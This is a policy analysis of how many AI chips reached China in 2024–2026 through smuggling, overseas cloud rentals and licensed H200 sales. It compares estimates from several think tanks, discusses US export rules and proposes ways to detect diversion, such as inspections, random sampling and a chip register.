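The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was fairly small but would probably grow. Its 2025 paper, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, gives a much larger estimate for 2024, with a median of 140,000 smuggled chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

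CNAS also used a simulation. It modelled front companies that buy small lots of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that order large quantities directly from manufacturers and send some on to China. Few large cases were public at the time, so CNAS had less evidence than Epoch AI did a year later.

As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for individual cards. These figures implied about 100,000 H100s in all, but CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Several dealers may have advertised the same chips.

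CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1–40%. Epoch AI's share is much higher, at a third, but it covers a longer period that includes 2025, when smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Its median for their computing power rose faster, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were more powerful Blackwells.

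CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips includes some A100s, which have about a third of an H100's computing speed. Epoch AI converts the estimate to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Other writers have treated all 140,000 chips as H100s.

### The gap in Malaysia's trade figures

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on court cases or dealers. The exporting and importing countries normally both record a shipment, so their totals should be similar. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares these records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

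Smuggling could explain the missing $3.2 billion. Smugglers have a reason to hide servers from Malaysian customs, whose records might reach American investigators, but less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since China does not ban Nvidia chips. They could therefore declare a server as something else when it leaves Malaysia and as a server when it enters China.

Malaysian officials have caught people trying this. In one case, someone had falsely declared a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers as electric components and was sending it to another Asian country (Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 AI servers, also bound for another Asian country, in the airport's free trade zone, an area where goods can pass through without formally entering Malaysia (The Standard's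 *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*). Both seizures came after the period Juniewicz studied, but they show how servers could be missing from Malaysia's export figures.

There are also innocent reasons for trade figures to disagree:

- **Freight and insurance.** Countries usually include these costs in the value of imports but not exports. They add a few per cent, whereas here they would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers.
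- **Timing.** A server that leaves in December may arrive in January. Over two years this makes little difference unless most of the trade took place in the last few weeks.
- **Product codes.** Malaysian officials may record a machine as computer parts and Chinese officials may record it as a server. This could account for a large part of the gap, and comparing broader categories of computer equipment would reveal it.
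- **Goods in transit.** Malaysia may leave goods that only pass through a free trade zone out of its exports. Some of these could be ordinary servers that need no US licence for China.
- **Country of origin.** China generally records where imported goods were made, while Malaysia records where its exports are going. A server built in Penang and sold through Hong Kong may count as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong and a Chinese import from Malaysia.

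Freight and timing can't explain much of the $3.2 billion gap, but product codes, transit and origin together might explain most of it. Malaysia has server factories, and many Asian electronics companies trade through Hong Kong. Smuggling is also a less straightforward explanation because, under the origin rule, a server built in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as Taiwanese. It would add to the gap only if the importer gave Malaysia as its origin.

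Malaysia imported enough hardware for smuggling on this scale. It bought $4.9 billion of AI chips and similar processors from Taiwan in 2024 and another $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The article relied on Taiwanese government data that a social media user had compiled. Even if smugglers had sent $3.2 billion of this hardware to China, most of it would have stayed for Malaysia's own data centres.

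At the price and mix of chips in Epoch AI's account of the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The trade gap is therefore consistent with Epoch AI's estimate but cannot confirm it, because the gap covers only one country and may include servers with no AI chips. Adding the 180,000 to the 660,000 would count servers smuggled through Malaysia twice.

### Nvidia's objections

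Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a large problem. In 2025 it said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", Tom's Hardware reported. Defendants in the Texas and Supermicro cases have since pleaded guilty, so the statement no longer holds as a general claim, though Nvidia may have found no proof against a particular customer at the time.

Nvidia's later description of smuggling as "a drop in the bucket" is easier to defend. If 660,000 H100-equivalents went to China, they were about 3% of the world's AI computing power, a small amount compared with Nvidia's total sales. But they were also about a third of the computing power inside China, so they made a big difference to developers there.

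Nvidia complains that smuggled chips come without official support, which can make them less useful. Epoch AI's total includes every chip that arrived through 2025, even if it broke down after six months. The usable amount is therefore somewhat smaller, though nobody has published failure rates for smuggled servers in China.

Some scepticism about the total is reasonable even without relying on Nvidia. The estimate multiplies the documented cases by about four, based on an assumed detection rate, and two cases make up most of the documented total. Another analyst's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents on news of the Supermicro indictment alone. Nvidia's statements don't address these weaknesses, although it is better placed to do so than outside analysts because it knows what it sold and has inspected some customers' sites. Inspections aren't conclusive, however.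 One of Epoch AI's cases, an order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese appliance company, was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff.

### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud companies have little reason to name their Chinese customers publicly. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents.

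The lower figure adds up what journalists and company statements have revealed about Chinese tenants. The upper figure starts from all the leading American-designed AI chips in the world and removes those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million.
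3. Removing the capacity that the leading US AI developers use leaves about 11 million.
4. Sorting through Nvidia's many smaller customers reduces this to about 9 million that are available to rent.

The 9 million is the most that Chinese companies could have rented, not an estimate of how much they did rent. To reach it, they would have to be the only customers renting these chips. King thinks the true number is probably around 670,000 if the press reports are accurate.

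ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a somewhat higher median of just over 1 million, with a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, made the estimate in spring 2026. He assigned a range to each known cluster in Southeast Asia, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, then multiplied the total to allow for unreported rentals.

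Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan provide about 37,500 H100-equivalents, and INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta provides about 6,000. Together, these deals with published chip counts make up less than 5% of the 1 million. Most of the total comes from much larger projects whose size is uncertain. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle built for ByteDance.

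Latency, the delay in sending data over long distances, probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large-scale training, though Zakaria suggested it probably does. During training, the chips constantly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, while the engineers in China mostly need to start the run and watch its progress. Tan found that ByteDance and Alibaba seem to have trained their best models in Southeast Asia. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than latency.

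### China's total and where it comes from

ChinaTalk also estimated that Chinese companies had lawfully bought foreign chips equivalent to about 460,000 H100s, with 1.5 million H20s making up nearly half of that computing power. It estimated that smugglers had supplied another 452,000 H100-equivalents and Chinese designers 904,000. Including rented chips, the total was 2.8 million, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

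Zakaria's total of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is slightly too high on its own assumptions. It counts each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's 2024 estimate as one H100-equivalent, then adds 312,000 for 2025. Using Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS figure would reduce the total to 415,000, a small change compared with the 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for 700,000 of the 904,000 chips counted as domestic production, but many of them contain TSMC dies and stockpiled foreign memory. No public data shows how many of the chips contain only Chinese-made parts.

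The next day, ChinaTalk published a second estimate under the same title, by Nick Corvino, who worked from demand for computing power instead of counting chips. He concluded that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other uses keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running at any moment. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these uses require 431,000 H100-equivalents. Training requires another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.

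Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the AI chips China has bought are working at any one time, since the rest are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million chips bought. Assuming 30% gives 1.9 million, and assuming 10% gives 5.6 million.

The two ChinaTalk estimates are close, and the analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished. (Corvino gives the supply estimate as 2.7 million, slightly below the published total.) But the demand estimate seems to count some idle chips twice, which would make the agreement weaker evidence. The 558,000 already includes chips that are installed but idle, while the 20% is supposed to be the share of all chips that are working. Averaged over a year, Corvino's training needs keep only about 34,000 chips busy. Adding those to the 237,000 and dividing by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published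 demand estimate. A count of workloads also doesn't show whether the chips were bought, smuggled or rented.

Official Chinese statistics are a better check on the chips inside the country. China's industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops (billion billion operations per second) of AI computing power at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Chinese officials normally quote this figure for 16-bit numbers, on which an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second, so the total is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. One reader of the ChinaTalk estimate pointed to a figure of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 in a government speech, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's supply estimate, excluding rented chips, is 1.8 million.

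Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power made since 2022 ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, while 72% ended up in the United States. ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100-equivalents would be about 9% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports that a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put China's share at 21%, but he was speaking of all computing capacity, not just AI.

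### Estimates for 2026

By October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled and rented chips. It expected the total to reach 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% coming from American-designed chips (ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026)). It also expected rented capacity to grow from 1 million in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute made that forecast before BIS restricted large rentals in November.

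An earlier forecast, from the start of 2026, covered only the chips China would acquire that year. The forecast total was 320,000 B300-equivalents, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. About 60% would come from licensed H200s (about 480,000 chips), about 25% from Huawei, and the rest from smuggled chips and illegally made Huawei chips. Probably only tens of thousands of H200s were in use on the mainland by December, so the largest part of the forecast now looks wrong. If China's total still grew as fast as the Institute for Progress thinks, other sources must have supplied much more than forecast.

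### Which figures can be compared

Some estimates measure the stock of computing power accumulated by a certain date, while others measure the flow arriving in a year. Rental figures measure the capacity available to Chinese tenants at one time.

| Estimate | Central figure | Range | Unit | Flow or stock | Owned or rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | Chips | Flow | Owned |
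| Epoch AI, smuggled in 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | H100-equivalents | Flow | Owned |
| Epoch AI, smuggled in 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million | H100-equivalents | Flow | Owned |
| Epoch AI, smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | H100-equivalents | Stock | Owned |
| ChinaTalk, smuggled through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | H100-equivalents | Stock | Owned |
| ChinaTalk, lawfully bought | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | H100-equivalents | Stock | Owned |
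| ChinaTalk, made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | H100-equivalents | Stock | Owned |
| ChinaTalk, rented | 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million | H100-equivalents | Capacity at one time | Rented |
| King, rented | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000–9 million | H100-equivalents | Capacity at one time | Rented |
| ChinaTalk, total supply | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | H100-equivalents | Stock plus rented capacity | Both |
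| ChinaTalk, total from demand | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million | H100-equivalents | Stock | Not separated |
| Institute for Progress, total in 2026 | 4.6 million | Not given | H100-equivalents | Stock plus rented capacity | Both |
| Forecast of acquisitions in 2026 | 800,000 | 375,000–1.5 million | H100-equivalents | Flow | Owned |

The fairest comparison of smuggling with renting uses medians for the same date and in the same unit. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented more than twice as much computing power as smugglers had brought in (1 million against 452,000). Even against Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure of 660,000, the rented amount is about 50% larger.

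These ranges overlap a great deal, so smuggling may have supplied more computing power than renting. The chance that renting supplied more is about three in four using Epoch AI's figure for smuggling, and nearly nine in ten using ChinaTalk's lower figure. Both calculations assume that the errors in the two estimates are independent and have the usual long upper tail, and that the published ranges accurately reflect the uncertainty.

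Comparing documented cases on each side is also reasonable. King's 670,000 is based mainly on reported rentals, and Epoch AI's 282,000 on reported diversions. But smugglers try harder than renters to stay hidden, so documented cases probably understate smuggling by a larger factor than they understate rentals.

King's 670,000 and Epoch AI's 660,000 make the routes look equal only because Epoch AI's figure includes an allowance for undetected cases and King's does not. Comparing King's 9 million with Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.6 million is more misleading, because the 9 million includes chips that other customers are using. CNAS's 140,000 covers a single year, so it cannot be compared with any total for renting.

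Even a sound comparison in H100-equivalents does not show what the chips can be used for. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* makes the general point that training a leading model requires a different kind of computing power from running a finished one. Rented chips are more likely than smuggled ones to come as one large cluster with Nvidia's support. But a renter loses access when the lease ends, while the owner of a smuggled server can run it until it breaks.

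If Megaspeed's audit finds the 50,000 missing chips in a data centre that serves Chinese customers, about 111,000 H100-equivalents would be reclassified from suspected smuggling to rented capacity. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling would fall by more than that amount, because Epoch multiplies its documented cases by about four.

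## What happens to one route when the other is closed or opened?

A Chinese developer that can no longer rent chips abroad can look for smuggled chips, apply for licensed ones, buy Chinese ones or manage with less computing power. A rule against rentals would achieve little if most developers could easily switch to smuggled chips. How many can switch depends on what each route offers them.

### The routes compared

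The table describes the situation in early December 2026. The first six rows matter most to a buyer and the last four to a US official.

| | Smuggled server | Rental abroad | Licensed H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About $3 million for eight B300s | About $7 per B300 per hour, less on long contracts | Roughly $30,000 per chip, plus a 25% tariff |
| Delay | Days if a dealer has stock | Short if an operator has spare chips, but large deals now need a licence | Months, for US and then Chinese approval |
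| Cluster size | Usually a few servers | Thousands of chips | Thousands of chips |
| Official support | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secrecy | High | Moderate, through shell companies | Low |
| Risk of being cut off | Low once installed | High | Low once installed |
| US visibility | Very low | Good only if operators report their customers | Good at the time of sale |
| US power to revoke | None | Strong | Future sales only |
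| US revenue | The normal price; dealers keep the markup | The normal price, from the operator | The normal price and the tariff |
| Risk of military use | High, because nobody screens buyers | Moderate | Moderate, because checks inside China are difficult |

Renting has become far cheaper relative to buying a smuggled server. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) gives a late-November rate of $7.19 per chip per hour, or about $504,000 a year for eight B300s. The $3 million price of a server with eight B300s in Shenzhen would cover about six years of rent. A year earlier, B300s rented for $4.55 an hour, and the Financial Times had found smuggled B200 servers for up to $489,000, equal to about 18 months of rent for eight B300s.

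A buyer who has the money may still be unable to get a server. *倒卖B300* (Reselling B300s), an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, describes a middleman called Zhou Zijie who flew to Shenzhen in August 2026 to find servers. At a hotel where the owner of a batch was supposedly staying, he met 40 or 50 people, all of them middlemen too. One seller with a server insisted that the buyer also order eight more for later delivery. After nearly two months, Zhou had not completed a sale.

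Caijing puts the factory price of a B300 server at about $550,000 and its October price in Shenzhen at more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.5 million. The difference, roughly $2 million per server, goes to smugglers and dealers, while Nvidia and the server maker earn about what they would from a lawful customer.

### The substitution argument

Critics of export controls often argue that closing one route just pushes demand into another. The argument has three premises:

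1. Companies that lose one route still want about as much computing power.
2. Another route offers chips that can do the same work at a price they will pay.
3. That route can supply more than it already does.

Even if all three hold, an increase in smuggling after a ban doesn't prove that the ban caused it, because Chinese demand for AI chips has been growing anyway. In July 2026 Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it was short of computing power, according to Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026). It would have wanted more chips that summer regardless of US policy.

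### After the H20 halt of April 2025

Chinese distributors began selling B200s about a month after the US government stopped H20 sales. The timing fits the substitution argument, but Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Blackwells in large numbers, so smugglers would probably have started selling them that spring anyway. The Supermicro case also suggests that large-scale smuggling was growing before the halt. Company-1 had been buying servers since 2024, and Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for his business about a week before BIS's letter to Nvidia.

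Smuggled B200s were also too few to replace the H20s. Three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). Measured by total processing performance (TPP), that is about 195,000 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times found $1 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 37,000 H100-equivalents if all of them were B200s. Even if the halt caused all of those sales, they replaced less than a fifth of the H20 order, though Nvidia had probably delivered some of that order before the halt.

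Reopening the H20 route should reduce smuggling, but this was not tested because Chinese buyers never got the H20s back in quantity.

### After the United States licensed the H200

The price of smuggled B300 servers rose after BIS began to license H200s in December 2025. If the licensed H200s were replacing smuggled chips, dealers should have had to cut their prices. The figures below come from Caijing (April, September and October); a June 2026 report on the Chinese news site Ifeng; Downing (2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*); Ferreira; and Fang (2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*).

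| Date in 2026 | Asking price for a B300 server | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1 million | BIS is approving H200 sales |
| June | Over $1.1 million | BIS has confirmed the headquarters test |
| September | Over $2.2 million | BIS is reviewing rentals abroad |
| 10 October | Over $2.5 million | |
| 9 November | $2.8 million | Nvidia is limiting its cloud partners' Chinese business |
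| Late November | Up to $3.4 million | The November rule is in force |
| Early December | $3 million | |

Most of the price increase came before the November rule, so the rule can't have caused it, although rumours of a rule may have contributed in the last few weeks before it. The prices also don't show that licensing fails to reduce smuggling, because few licensed H200s had reached mainland China and an H200 is a poor substitute for a B300.

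Ifeng blamed the June price on a US crackdown on diversion routes, but growing demand is another explanation. B300 rents in the US, where no export rule keeps customers from the chips, rose by about 70% in the year to the end of October 2026, which gives some idea of how much demand could account for. The Shenzhen price rose much faster, to between 2.4 and 3.1 times its April level in six months. Worldwide demand probably explains part of that increase, and tighter enforcement and speculation probably explain the rest. Caijing found restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners trying to become B300 middlemen.

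Sales figures would help separate these causes. Dealers would be selling fewer servers if enforcement were driving up prices, and more if demand were. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues from trade data that smuggling grew. The servers that China recorded as coming from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary servers, and the average rose sharply in 2026. The paper puts the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more for the year.

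The public data, described as "infallible", has the same weaknesses as the gap in Malaysia's trade figures. It could also include licensed H200 servers built in Malaysia. But if even half of the $11 billion was smuggled, smuggling grew in the same year that the United States began licensing H200s.

### Since 19 November 2026

Some operators are trying to sell chips they bought for Chinese tenants, which is the clearest sign of disruption. Stan reported that sellers have offered thousands of B300s since the rule took effect, and that one told the marketplace GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Other operators are keeping their chips and looking for American tenants. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, but the total doesn't separate delays from cancellations. Operators have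 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or end a Chinese customer's access.

Rents are better evidence of cause than the price of smuggled servers. The index that Stan cites fell by 7% between the end of October and 24 November, while Fang reports that B300 rents inside China have risen by almost 10% since mid-November. Growing demand for AI would have pushed both up. One would expect this difference if Chinese customers had lost capacity abroad and started looking for it at home. However, the data cover only a few weeks, and part of the 7% fall may have come before the rule.

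This is also evidence that companies are switching to smuggled chips. BIS has not licensed B300s for China, so a company that rents one in Shanghai is almost certainly using a smuggled chip. So far the extra demand has mainly raised the price. Dealers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300s and could offer only older chips such as the H200, H100 and A100.

The third premise, that the other route can supply more, is therefore the weakest, at least in the short term. Smugglers and rental companies depend on the same supply of servers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. This hurts smugglers as well as rental companies. But an operator in Johor with 1,000 B300s and no tenant may be tempted by a buyer who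 pays five times the American price and asks for delivery to Hong Kong. No public report shows where the chips now on sale have gone.

There is no public evidence yet that Chinese tenants have disguised their contracts to avoid the rule. Any that succeeded would look like ordinary foreign customers, as Alibaba's shell company in Singapore did before the rule.

Chinese companies may also move to other legal options. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun shifting their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that Fang cites. But these chips are in limited supply. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even if it made far more chips than most analysts expected. Tan predicted in May that a rule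 covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent inside the United States instead, though nobody has reported a large move yet.

### Moonshot's dependence on chips abroad

Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. Unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say the company expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. The expected delay suggests that Moonshot could not easily replace rented chips with smuggled or Chinese ones.

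If each new model needs the same amount of computing power and nothing else delays releases, a doubling of the interval between them means that Moonshot has lost about half its usable computing power and has not replaced it. In practice, each model tends to need more computing power than the last. OODA Loop's *Moonshot AI plans larger model despite US chip restrictions* summarises a report by The Information that Kimi K4 would be larger than K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and would require more Nvidia chips.

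Moonshot's estimate applies to a complete loss of access, but the rule still allows small rentals and licensed ones. American developers are also making it harder for Chinese companies to train models on the answers of American ones, which is called distillation. Partly for this reason, Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late before the rule. The company has released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion weights and, according to Z.AI, performs like models three or four times the size. Companies that lose a route may therefore meet some of their demand by making models more efficient instead of ordering smuggled servers.

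Moonshot may already have used both routes at once. The White House accused it of acquiring GB300 servers and using GB300s in Thailand, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. If the accusation is right, Moonshot had smuggled servers in addition to rented ones, and it has a supplier it could ask for more.

### Should the United States have left rentals legal?

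Tan makes the fullest case for leaving rentals alone, though he expects that Washington will eventually have to restrict them. A Chinese company that rents has to come back for each new generation of chips, and the US government can cut it off whenever it chooses. Until then, American companies earn money from the rentals, and intelligence agencies may learn what the Chinese company is doing. Tan argues that the government can cut off access only once, so doing it early would waste the option. It could also speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, or provoke retaliation from a country that makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons manufacturers need.

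Supporters of restrictions reply that Chinese developers are now training leading models on rented chips. Mike Lawler, the congressman who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. Ending a rental also can't undo finished training, so if the US government waits until a Chinese model is dangerous, the developer will already have its weights.

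The visibility argument is stronger for American cloud companies than for the foreign ones that Chinese customers have mostly used. BIS could have collected information about the foreign companies' tenants earlier, but *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it began mapping them only in August 2026. For most of the time that rentals were legal, the United States accepted the drawbacks of allowing them but gained little intelligence.

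Advocates of tolerance were right that Washington could withdraw access quickly, since operators were looking for new customers within a week of the rule. They also had reason to worry about harm to other countries' economies. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), and Chinese companies dominate the region's rental market, according to Garcia Herrero's *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026). The Malaysian government has nevertheless cooperated so far, advising data centres not to serve seven companies that the United States had blacklisted, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

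### Would licensed sales reduce smuggling?

Licensed sales should take some customers from smugglers. An approved company might pay about $37,500 for an H200, including the tariff, and get official support, while Northwestern Polytechnical University paid $61,500 each for two in October 2026. BIS also learns from licensing who the approved buyers are. Nvidia also argues that access to American chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

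But licensed sales could supply much more computing power than the smuggling they replace. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) modelled sales of the B30A, a proposed Blackwell chip with half the power of a B300. Under a ban, with smugglers taking 4% of American-designed chips, the United States would gain 11.7 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. If Nvidia instead sold China 26% of its planned production, the US gain would be 4 times China's. These figures imply that smuggling would bring China about 276,000 B300-equivalents and licensed sales about 1.1 million, four times as many.

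If all 879,000 approved H200 chips had arrived, they would have provided nearly twice the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought into China in 2025. IFP also argues that, while factories are short of capacity, each H200 exported reduces US computing power by more than it adds to China's, because the same capacity could make newer chips.

An official who cares mostly about military use might still accept more chips in exchange for knowing who has them, but licences do little about the most worrying buyers. Northwestern Polytechnical University is blacklisted, so it has to use the grey market no matter how many H200s Tencent can buy. Developers who want Blackwells also have a reason to keep paying smugglers.

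Beijing has so far prevented a real test of how legal sales affect smuggling. IFP predicted in October 2025 that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia imports would probably be short-lived or shrink if Beijing wanted to avoid falling further behind, but a year later China was still holding back most of the licensed H200s. If it releases the stock reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the price of a smuggled H200 in Shenzhen should fall sharply, though the price of a B300 may hardly change.

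## What would stop smuggling?

Smuggling AI chips to China is already a crime, so the measures under discussion in Washington are meant to raise the chance that someone notices a diversion and to increase the consequences for the people behind it.

At recent prices, seizures alone would not stop smuggling. In October 2026 a B300 server cost about $550,000 from the factory and sold for about $2.5 million in Shenzhen. If smugglers lose only the servers when caught, and their other costs are small, they at least break even unless officials seize more than 78% of shipments. At the 50% markup of 2025, the break-even point was 33%. No customs service seizes close to 78% of shipments of any good, so deterrence has to come mostly from prison sentences and from sellers who refuse the orders.

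### What BIS can check now

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year to cover every controlled product and destination. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the Trump administration requested $450 million for 2027. They think even this would not fully make up for BIS's lack of resources and outdated technology. The request is also less than the value of the servers that the Supermicro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks, which was $510 million.

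In 2025, BIS had roughly 150 enforcement agents and about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2024, one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time, on goods ranging from aircraft parts to laboratory equipment.

Malaysia bought $6.45 billion of processors from Taiwan in early 2025. At $40,000 each, that would be about 160,000 chips, or 20,000 servers. BIS could not inspect them one by one, but one visit can cover a data centre with thousands of servers. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of known diversions, so large sites also matter most. If each visit cost $50,000, inspecting the 200 largest foreign sites twice a year would cost $20 million. BIS could afford that, but it would also need trained staff and the host governments' agreement.

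Inspectors also need to know what they should find. Export filings show what a company has received, but not what it still has. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS requires logs and half-yearly reports only from data centres in a programme for pre-approved buyers. Without a current list, an inspector can count the servers in a building but can't tell how many are missing.

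### Better inspections

The Supermicro case shows how an inspection can fail. Besides the replica servers, Avellar and Grunewald note that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the visit. They recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance, check labels for tampering and make sure the machines work.

Random sampling would make inspections much more effective. Suppose a company bought 1,000 servers and sent 400 to China. An inspector who picks ten serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines running has a 99% chance of picking at least one missing server (1 − 0.6¹⁰). If only 50 are missing, ten picks have a 40% chance of finding one, and the inspector needs about 60 picks to reach 95%. These odds hold only if the company doesn't choose the sample or have days to prepare for it.

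Video inspections cost less than visits. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to a particular rack, or ask for an unscripted action to show that the video is live. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method below a visit, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video.

They also suggest asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship each chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office, where staff would check it and return it. Data centres already replace broken chips. In one study of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45% a year. Removing a few more would not be a great burden, although in the newest racks a technician may have to pull out a tray that holds four chips. One weakness is that the deadline leaves time to fly a smuggled chip back from China, since Shenzhen is about four hours from Kuala Lumpur by air. Requiring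 owners to use an established courier that records where it collected the package would help. Nobody has tried this method for export controls.

Private auditors could do much of this work if BIS accredited them, but no accreditation system exists yet. The main objection is that an auditor paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient, like the alleged "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case. BIS could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fee.

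### Better use of data

BIS could better choose what to inspect by combining export filings, company registers and foreign trade records. C4ADS and SemiAnalysis used public data to find suspicious trade, with far fewer legal powers than BIS. Software could flag a two-month-old company that orders $50 million of servers, or a data centre that buys more hardware than its grid connection can power. Avellar and Grunewald propose a BIS platform on which language models would review much of the paperwork.

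Checking documents would be cheap compared with sending inspectors abroad, but BIS's own data has a large gap. Exporters file in the Automated Export System when goods leave the United States, so a server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia need not appear in it. Forged documents can also be consistent with each other. Avellar and Grunewald therefore rate document checks as low in effectiveness on their own and useful mainly against less sophisticated smugglers.

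### Notice of large sales and a chip register

BIS could require sellers to report large sales before shipping the chips. A licence exception created in 2023 similarly required exporters of some slightly weaker chips to notify BIS 25 days before sending them to China. Notice of sales to other countries would have given officials a chance to ask about Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Supermicro case, while it was still placing its $2.5 billion of orders.

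The November 2026 rule makes a duty to notify partly unnecessary, because it requires licences for Malaysia and four other countries. The duty would still be useful for sales elsewhere, such as the servers that a buyer allegedly tried to order through a Japanese company. Sellers would object to the delay and to disclosing their customers. BIS would also need staff to read the notices, since unread notices would give honest sellers extra work without stopping any smugglers.

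A register would go further by recording the serial number, owner and location of each chip. If a server turned up in Shenzhen, officials could look up the last declared owner of its chips. A company that claimed to have resold 1,000 chips would have to name the buyer, and the buyer would have to confirm the sale. The register would also give inspectors the list of chips they now lack.

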